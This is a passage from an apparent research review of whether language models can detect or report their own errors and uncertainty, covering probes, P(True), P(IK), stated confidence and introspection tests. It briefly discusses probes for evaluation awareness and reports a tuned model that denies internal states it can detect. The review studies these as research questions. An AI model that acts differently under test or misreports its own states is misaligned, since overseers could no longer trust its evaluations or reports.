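Researchers can choose training examples that make a shortcut useless instead of measuring how much it contributes. Devbunova (2026) did this in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* for a different property, whether a model's hidden states distinguish a test from ordinary use. Earlier studies had trained probes to separate benchmark questions from users' requests, but benchmark questions usually have a rigid layout, such as four lettered options, while users write freely.

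Devbunova trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in the usual way, to distinguish benchmark questions from real users' requests. She then had another model rewrite users' requests in a benchmark layout. The probe classified 94.5% of the rewritten requests as tests. It classified none of the prompts from a conversational test as tests, though all of them were. Rewriting the requests in formal, academic language without changing the layout had almost no effect, so the probe was responding to layout rather than tone.

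When Devbunova trained a new probe on all four combinations of purpose and layout, it misclassified only 7.2% of the rewritten requests and classified every conversational test prompt correctly. The new probe may have learned to identify the source datasets, since the training and test prompts came from the same ones. Still, the first result shows that near-perfect accuracy on the usual contrast was almost no evidence that the probe detected the intended property.

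The equivalent for confabulation would be to include equal numbers of right and wrong answers for each topic, question template and level of popularity. A probe would then have to predict which facts about minor politicians the model gets wrong, because detecting that a question is about a minor politician would no longer be enough.

### Human difficulty and model difficulty

Balancing questions on surface features does not remove differences in general difficulty, which a trained model may detect much better than a word-based classifier does. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) compared how hard about 4,000 problems from American school mathematics competitions were for people and for models. Difficulty for people was estimated from students' results, and difficulty for each model was measured by the share of its sampled answers that were right.

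Linear probes on the states before the answer had to predict each of these. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means the predicted order is perfect and 0 means the prediction is useless. GPT-OSS-20B can reason at different lengths before it answers:

| Prediction | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GPT-OSS-20B, short reasoning | GPT-OSS-20B, long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human difficulty, from hidden state | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
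| Human difficulty, from words | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Model's success rate, from hidden state | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| Model's success rate, from words | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.25 |

The hidden states predict how hard a problem is for people much better than they predict whether the model will solve it. A probe for the model's errors could therefore get much of its score from human difficulty, if the same problems are hard for both. But in GPT-OSS-20B, probes trained on the model's own results predicted its failures better than the human difficulty scores did at every length of reasoning, so these probes detect something beyond what students find hard.

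As GPT-OSS reasons for longer, its success becomes harder to predict from its state before it starts, as expected when more of the outcome depends on reasoning that hasn't happened yet. The small number of samples probably exaggerates the decline. Lugoloobi and colleagues drew only five answers per problem from this model, and when it gets most problems right all five times, those problems tie, leaving few differences in success rate to predict.

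Transfer between datasets also doesn't show whether a probe reads the model's state or only the difficulty of the question. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a probe trained on GSM8K's school problems predicted errors on MATH, a set of competition problems, with an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.85 for a probe trained on MATH itself. The GSM8K probe evidently learned more than the wording of one dataset, but a probe that detected only mathematical difficulty would transfer just as well.

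In the paper's one comparison with a base model, the probe's AUROC for Qwen2.5-7B rose after instruction tuning from 0.769 to 0.838 on MATH and from 0.666 to 0.777 on GSM8K. The paper doesn't report how well a word-based classifier predicts the base model's errors, but for Qwen2.5-Math-7B such a classifier scored 0.76 on MATH and 0.57 on GSM8K. If the base model's errors are about as predictable from words, its hidden state adds almost nothing on MATH and about 0.1 on GSM8K. This estimate is rough because the two models get different problems wrong, but it shows that a base model's AUROC of 0.77 may not be evidence of self-knowledge.

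### Errors that resemble recall

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, provide more direct evidence about base models. They gave the base versions of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 12,293 incomplete sentences about a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth, such as "The name of the father of [person] is". This format suits a base model because the natural continuation is an answer.

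They divided the wrong answers by how much the output depended on the person's name. For each sentence, they blocked the attention that carries information from the name to the end of the prompt and measured how much the output probabilities changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they called the error an associated hallucination. An example would be completing "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago", a city the model strongly associates with him. If the change was smaller, they called it an unassociated hallucination. An example might be giving "Portland" as the birthplace of Brenda Johnston when the model has learned nothing about her. Of Llama's 8,787 errors, 84% were unassociated.

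The researchers then tested how well different measures separate each type of error from correct answers. For Llama, the AUROCs were:

| Measure | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probe on the person's name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Person's popularity on Wikipedia | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| Agreement among five sampled answers | 0.84 | 0.62 |

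Unassociated errors may be so easy to detect because the hidden states before them look similar from one unknown person to the next. When the model retrieves little about a person, the state at the end of the prompt mostly reflects the sentence template. By layer 25, the states before unassociated errors had an average cosine similarity of about 0.5, compared with about 0.2 for both correct answers and associated errors.

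Associated errors resemble correct answers partly by definition, because Cheang and colleagues selected these errors for depending heavily on the name. They acknowledge this for the attention results, and offer as independent support two other tests, in which they corrupted the hidden states at the name or at the end of the prompt. Both tests had similar effects on associated errors and correct answers, and much weaker effects on unassociated errors. But these tests also measure reliance on the name, so they aren't completely independent.

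Unassociated errors are close to confabulations in the strict sense, because the model spreads its probability over many possible answers and the one it gives depends partly on chance. Associated errors are more like the mistakes a model repeats. The match isn't exact, because the two types of error are defined by attention to a name, while confabulations are defined by variation between samples. Still, the results suggest that a base model's hidden state contains a strong signal before many confabulations and a weak one before errors based on a real association.

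Much of that strong signal may come from familiarity. Popularity alone has an AUROC of 0.87 on unassociated errors, so the probe adds only 0.06. The probe's advantage is larger on associated errors, where its AUROC is 0.69 and popularity's is 0.48. This could mean the base model has some information about the particular fact. But the model may also be more accurate on some of the four question types than on others, which a popularity score doesn't measure. A classifier given both the question type and the person's popularity would be a better baseline.

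The weak signal matters most for questions about famous people. For the least popular people, 1% of Llama's answers were associated errors and 94% were unassociated errors. For the most popular, 14% were associated errors and 34% were unassociated, so almost a third of the errors were associated ones, which are hard to detect.

Cheang and colleagues also fine-tuned the base Llama to refuse. After training on 1,000 unassociated errors paired with refusals and 1,000 correct answers, it refused 82% of new questions that had led to unassociated errors, 28% of those that had led to associated errors, and 29.5% of the questions it had previously answered correctly. When they trained it on associated errors instead, it refused only 33% of new questions of that type. Fine-tuning apparently generalises much better when the base model already separates the errors from correct answers. The new questions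 used the same four templates, though, so this doesn't show that refusals would generalise to other topics.

### The random-weights control

Text classifiers have a weakness as controls because their inputs are much simpler than a probe's. A hidden state has thousands of numbers, and even a meaningless transformation of the question can preserve which words it contains. To check whether this explains a probe's accuracy, researchers can train another probe on the hidden states that a network with the same architecture but random weights produces for the same questions. The labels must come from the trained model's answers, since a random network would get everything wrong.

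The random network has learned no facts, so if its probe predicts the trained model's errors, the information must come from the question. The trained model's probe should have to beat the random network's score. This control also uses the same number of inputs and the same fitting procedure, so it helps reveal overfitting.

Tamoyan and colleagues ran a control of this kind by testing Pythia with random weights. The probe did better with pretrained weights, but it still beat its baseline by less than 3 points.

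If a probe does better on the trained model than on a random network, the signal depends on training, but it may not concern the model's own knowledge. A trained network learns that the birthplace of a reserve goalkeeper is harder to recall than the capital of France, which is true for almost any model. A stricter control would train a probe on the hidden states of a different base model of similar ability and use it to predict the first model's errors. The most informative questions are those that only one of the two models gets right. If each model's errors on these questions are predicted better by its own states than by the other model's, general difficulty can't explain the advantage.

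## Whether a base model can say how sure it is

Someone who sees only a model's text can't use a signal that takes a probe to read. To warn them, the model has to express its uncertainty in its output, for instance by judging its own answer or stating how confident it is. A base model hasn't been trained to do this, so researchers have to write a prompt that a judgment would naturally follow. Kadavath and colleagues worked out the main methods in 2022, and later studies build on them.

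### Lettered options and "none of the above"

The researchers tested four base models with 0.8, 3, 12 and 52 billion parameters, each pretrained on 850 billion tokens. They began with multiple-choice questions with lettered options, so the model only had to write a letter. In this format, the largest models were well calibrated on BIG-bench, a large collection of varied tasks. Calibration nearly always improved with model size, and also when the prompt included five solved examples. It was worse in BIG-bench's default format, where the model has to write out the whole option.

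A model can do well on such questions by comparing the listed options, without judging whether any of them is right. So the researchers replaced the last option in each MMLU question with "none of the above". Accuracy fell sharply, and even the 52-billion-parameter model chose the new option too rarely. Putting 20 examples in the prompt didn't help.

This seems to be evidence against self-knowledge, because recognizing that none of the options is right is a bit like recognizing that you have no good answer. But the bias could also come from the pretraining text, if "none of the above" is rarely the right option in the exams there. A true-or-false format worked much better. When the prompt proposed one answer and asked whether it was true, the largest model was well calibrated except at the extremes, where it was overconfident.

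A quick extra experiment tested a model that had gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The probabilities it gave to the answer letters were badly calibrated, but a single temperature setting of 2.5 largely fixed this on three benchmarks. This setting raises each option's probability to the power 1/2.5 and rescales the results to add up to 1. With two options, it turns 99% into about 86%.

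Changing the temperature never changes which option is most probable. With two options, it also keeps the questions in the same order of confidence, so it can't improve the AUROC. RLHF therefore seems to have exaggerated this model's confidence while preserving most of the underlying information. The researchers warn that heavier reinforcement learning might do damage that adjusting the temperature can't fix.

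### P(True): judging an answer it has just written

Kadavath and colleagues measured P(True) on free-form questions by sampling an answer from the model, putting it into a new prompt as a "proposed answer" followed by the options "(A) True" and "(B) False", and reading off the probability the model assigned to A. This method uses no fine-tuning, so the result comes from the base model itself.

The largest model's answers with a P(True) above 50% were much more likely to be right than its answers in general. This was the average result across trivia, arithmetic, maths word problems, programming and LAMBADA, a test of filling in a missing word in a passage. Judging its own samples was harder than judging the benchmark's options, probably because a model's own wrong answers tend to be ones it rates as plausible.

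With a general-purpose prompt containing six hand-written examples, which the paper calls zero-shot, P(True) was poorly calibrated and often close to 50%. Twenty examples from the same task made it reasonably calibrated. They improved the AUROC much less, as we'd expect if the base model could already tell many right answers from wrong ones and the examples mainly taught it which probabilities to assign.

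The model judged short answers more accurately when the prompt also showed it five of its own samples. If four of the five agree, the model can use that agreement, which an outside observer would otherwise have to count. The improvement suggests that P(True) on a single answer doesn't use all the information in the model's distribution of answers.

P(True) also doesn't seem to need special access to the state that produced the answer. Larger models were better at judging answers, including other models' answers, so the largest model judged a small model's answers better than the small model did. It's probably best to think of P(True) as the model fact-checking its own answer.

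### P(IK): predicting success from the question

The model estimates P(IK), by contrast, before it answers. Kadavath and colleagues considered training the model to write this estimate as a percentage. Early experiments showed no major benefit from examples in the prompt, so they instead added an extra output, called a value head, that computes the estimate from the model's state at the last token of the question.

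A base model can't give a P(IK) from a prompt alone, because the number comes from an added value head whose output is meaningless before training. The researchers sampled 30 answers to each TriviaQA question and trained the model to predict the share that were right. P(IK) is therefore much closer to an own-error probe than to a report, since the head is fitted to graded answers and its output never appears in the model's text. It is also a more powerful predictor than a linear probe, because the training adjusted the whole model along with the head.

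The table shows the AUROC for predicting which questions the largest model would get right. In one run the researchers trained P(IK) only on trivia, and in the other on every task except GSM8K:

| Test questions | Trained on trivia only | Trained on all tasks except GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
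| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 |

A predictor trained on trivia does surprisingly well on arithmetic. But the arithmetic problems range from single-digit to five-digit addition, so the predictor can probably infer much of a problem's difficulty from the length of its numbers. Transfer to the other three tasks is much weaker, and calibration is often poor even where the ranking is good.

P(IK) depends on the information in the prompt as well as how obscure the question is. It was 18% for a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame began in 2013. When the researchers put the Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, it rose to 78%, although they had trained it only on questions without accompanying text.

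They also tried to separate self-knowledge from general difficulty, using two 12-billion-parameter models with different pretraining data. They trained a P(IK) for each and looked at the trivia questions that only one of the two got right:

| | Only model A is right (650 questions) | Only model B is right (826 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Model A's average P(IK) | 0.463 | 0.408 |
| Model B's average P(IK) | 0.409 | 0.477 |

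Each model gives a higher P(IK) to the questions it gets right itself, which general difficulty can't explain. However, each predictor was trained on its own model's graded answers. If model A is better at sport questions, its predictor could learn from the labels that A usually answers them correctly, without using any information in A's state about the particular question.

To address this, the researchers also trained each model to predict its own successes and, separately, the other model's. For model A's successes, the AUROC was 0.863 whichever model they started from. For model B's, it was 0.872 starting from B and 0.846 starting from A. On average, starting from a model's own weights raised the AUROC by only about 0.013. A similar model could learn to pick up most of what P(IK) picks up in these two base models just as well.

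### Stated confidence and the delegate game

When a model writes a number like "80%", it comes closer to what people usually mean by saying how sure it is. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models*, a 2026 study of Llama-3.1-8B, compared such statements with the model's uncertainty when it answers. The researchers gave the model each multiple-choice question in two separate passes, once to state its confidence and once to answer. In the answering pass, they measured how widely it spread its probability over the options.

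In the base model, stated confidence matched this uncertainty better than chance. Both instruction tuning and training a LoRA adapter on the task improved the match. The researchers conclude that the model already has internal structure for weak self-evaluation, and that later training connects this structure to what the model reports. This is the most direct evidence that a base model can state something about its own uncertainty, though a better-than-chance match could still be very weak.

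This test compares a model's stated confidence with the probabilities it assigns to its answers, not with whether those answers are correct. A model that gives 95% probability to a wrong option and then states 95% confidence has reported its uncertainty perfectly. Stated confidence is therefore useful as a warning of errors only to the extent that the underlying probabilities track accuracy. Instruction tuning usually makes those probabilities overconfident, so a tuned model could report them more faithfully than its base version and still be no better at stating its chance of being right.

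The study also used the Delegate Game from Ackerman's (2025) *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*. The model sees a question and either answers it or passes it to a teammate, with the goal of getting as many questions right as a team as possible. Before the game starts, the prompt shows how the teammate did on similar questions. If the teammate is right 60% of the time, the model should delegate whenever its own chance of being right is below 60%. The model never has to describe its confidence, so it can't succeed by imitating how people talk about being sure.

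A model could still succeed by delegating questions that look hard. Ackerman therefore controlled for features of the question such as topic and length and, where possible, for the model's own guess of how many college-educated people would know the answer. After these controls, the correlation between choosing to answer and having been right in an earlier test never exceeded 0.3 across 17 models and four sets of questions. The correlation between choosing to answer and the spread of the model's answer probabilities reached almost 0.5 in the best model. All the models were post-trained, and some hardly ever delegated, even to a teammate with a perfect record. This suggests that habits from post-training can keep a model from acting on its uncertainty.

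Training Llama-3.1-8B on the Delegate Game also improved its stated confidence, although the training labels were only "answer" or "delegate". Because the labels contained no numbers, the improvement is hard to explain as the model merely learning to write more sensible ones. It might have learned to recognise difficult questions, which would help with both tasks. The study's interventions on the hidden states are some evidence for a more specific link, because they changed stated confidence while mostly preserving answer accuracy.

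*Reusable Uncertainty Representations Support Metacognitive Behavior in Llama-3.3-70B* reports a similar result in a larger, instruction-tuned model. Directions that tracked uncertainty during ordinary answering also predicted the model's stated confidence and whether it delegated, and steering along them changed how often it delegated. Removing them had weaker and less consistent effects, so the model probably has other ways of deciding whether to delegate.

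Such transfer isn't universal. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) trained models either to state their confidence on one question or to pick which of two questions they were more likely to get right. Training on one task didn't improve performance on the other. If training simply connected a single internal estimate to the model's output, we would expect at least some benefit, because choosing between two questions only requires comparing their estimates.

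### Detecting an injected concept

A negative result for base models comes from a different kind of self-report. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), researchers added a vector for a concept such as "bread" to a model's hidden states and asked the model whether it detected an "injected thought". In control trials, they asked the same question without injecting anything.

The base version of Gemma 3 27B said yes in 42.3% of control trials, which had no injection. With an injection, it said yes in 39.5% to 41.7% of trials at every strength except the highest, so its answers at those strengths didn't indicate whether an injection had occurred. The instruction-tuned version detected injections only some of the time but had no false alarms in control trials. This remained true when the researchers replaced its chat template with plain text, so the template can't fully explain the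 difference between the two versions.

They then tested OLMo-3.1-32B at several stages of post-training, and trained adapters of their own on 5,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The table shows how much more often each version reported an injection when there was one than when there wasn't:

| Version of OLMo-3.1-32B | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Released SFT checkpoint | −11.5 |
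| Released DPO checkpoint | +9.8 |
| SFT checkpoint plus DPO adapter | +14.4 |
| SFT checkpoint plus further SFT on the preferred answers | −13.5 |
| Base model plus DPO adapter, without SFT | +8.4 |

The ability appears with DPO but not with SFT, even when SFT uses the same preferred answers. Oddly, the SFT versions have negative scores. A model whose answers didn't depend on the injection would score about zero, so the SFT versions' answers do depend on it, but in the wrong direction. Perhaps the injection stops the model from saying "yes" when it otherwise would have.

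In the last row, a small amount of preference training was enough to produce some detection in a model that had never been through SFT. That might mean the base model's states already contained most of the necessary information. But the researchers also traced the mechanism and found a circuit that makes "no" the default answer and switches this default off when something is unusual. They report that base models don't have this circuit.

  

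All this is weak evidence about confabulation. Estimating its own uncertainty can help a model predict text, but detecting edits to its activations could not have lowered the loss during pretraining, because no one edits activations then. Confabulation also happens without outside interference, when the model is processing an ordinary question and lacks a fact.

The base model may also say "yes" so often because a dialogue in which a researcher asks an AI about injected thoughts reads like science fiction, where "yes" is a plausible next line. A fairer test would put several solved examples in the prompt, with real injections during some of them, and measure the probability of "yes" instead of counting replies. If that probability were the same with and without an injection, the base model would have no usable signal for this task. P(True) passes the equivalent test, since the 52-billion-parameter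 model gave clearly different values to right and wrong answers.

Tuned models can also detect more than they report. When the researchers removed the refusal direction from the tuned Gemma model, its detection rate for injections rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while its false alarm rate rose from 0% to 7.3%. Post-training had apparently taught the model to deny having internal states, which kept it from reporting injections it could detect.

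### What confidence training teaches

Yax, Palminteri and Oudever (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy*, report a much larger effect of training. They asked ten models to state, before answering a multiple-choice question, how likely they were to get it right. Before training, the correlation between these estimates and the models' accuracy was 0.04. After the models were trained on graded questions, it was 0.73 on topics left out of the training.

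The paper calls the models "untrained" at the start, but this only means they had no confidence training. Eight of the ten were post-trained, and only Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3.5-9B-Base were base models, so the figure of 0.04 mostly reflects assistants. That figure is small but not zero (standard error 0.01), so it doesn't contradict the finding that Llama-3.1-8B's stated confidence is slightly informative.

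The two correlations also use different measures of confidence. Before training, Yax and colleagues took the first number in the five tokens the model wrote, which in a base model might not be a confidence. After training, they read the confidence from a linear probe on top of a LoRA adapter, and the model could no longer answer questions with the adapter on. They acknowledge the difference and point out that an untrained probe would give arbitrary numbers.

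A probe trained on the unmodified model would be a better baseline. Yeom and colleagues' probe of the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 base model suggests that a model's internal states can be informative even when its stated confidence isn't. So the rise from 0.04 to 0.73 shouldn't be read as how much self-knowledge training created.

The more useful result is about what the trained confidence measures. Yax and colleagues compared it with accuracy, which they define as the probability the model gives to the right option, and with output consistency, which is high when the model concentrates its probability on one option. For M options and an answer distribution with entropy H,

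$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{H}{\log M}$$

If a model gives 97% probability to one of four options and 1% to each of the others, its consistency is 0.88. Its accuracy is 0.97 if the favoured option is right and 0.01 if it is wrong.

On arithmetic, where the test problems closely resembled the training problems, the post-trained Qwen3.5-9B's confidence correlated more with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). On medical questions, where the test topics were quite different from the training topics, its confidence correlated more with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). Across the models, confidence began to follow consistency early in training, and this carried over to other datasets. It followed accuracy only later, and only on questions similar to the training data.

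This suggests that a model can easily learn to report how settled its answer is, but needs an answer key to learn which of its settled answers are wrong. On the medical questions, the trained model gave high confidence to many consistently wrong answers. It also never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the level of guessing, although its actual accuracy was lower on many questions. This makes sense, because a model that could detect that its top-ranked option was probably wrong would usually have ranked another one first. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) draws a similar distinction using a task in which models can abstain.

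A model's stated confidence may also have little to do with that particular model. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (Moran, 2026) compared the stated confidence of 20 frontier models on the same questions. On factual recall, a single scale shared by all the models explained most of the variation, as if they were all rating how hard each question was. The remaining differences between models hardly predicted which of them would be right, and predicted nothing after correcting for each model's general level of confidence.

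These results can't show whether base models can say how sure they are, because post-training might have taught all 20 models similar habits of expressing confidence. To avoid this problem, researchers could adapt the two-model test that Kadavath and colleagues ran on P(IK) by giving two base models the same few-shot prompt and comparing the confidence they state. If either model stated higher confidence on the questions it gets right itself, that difference would have to come from pretraining, since neither model would have been fine-tuned.
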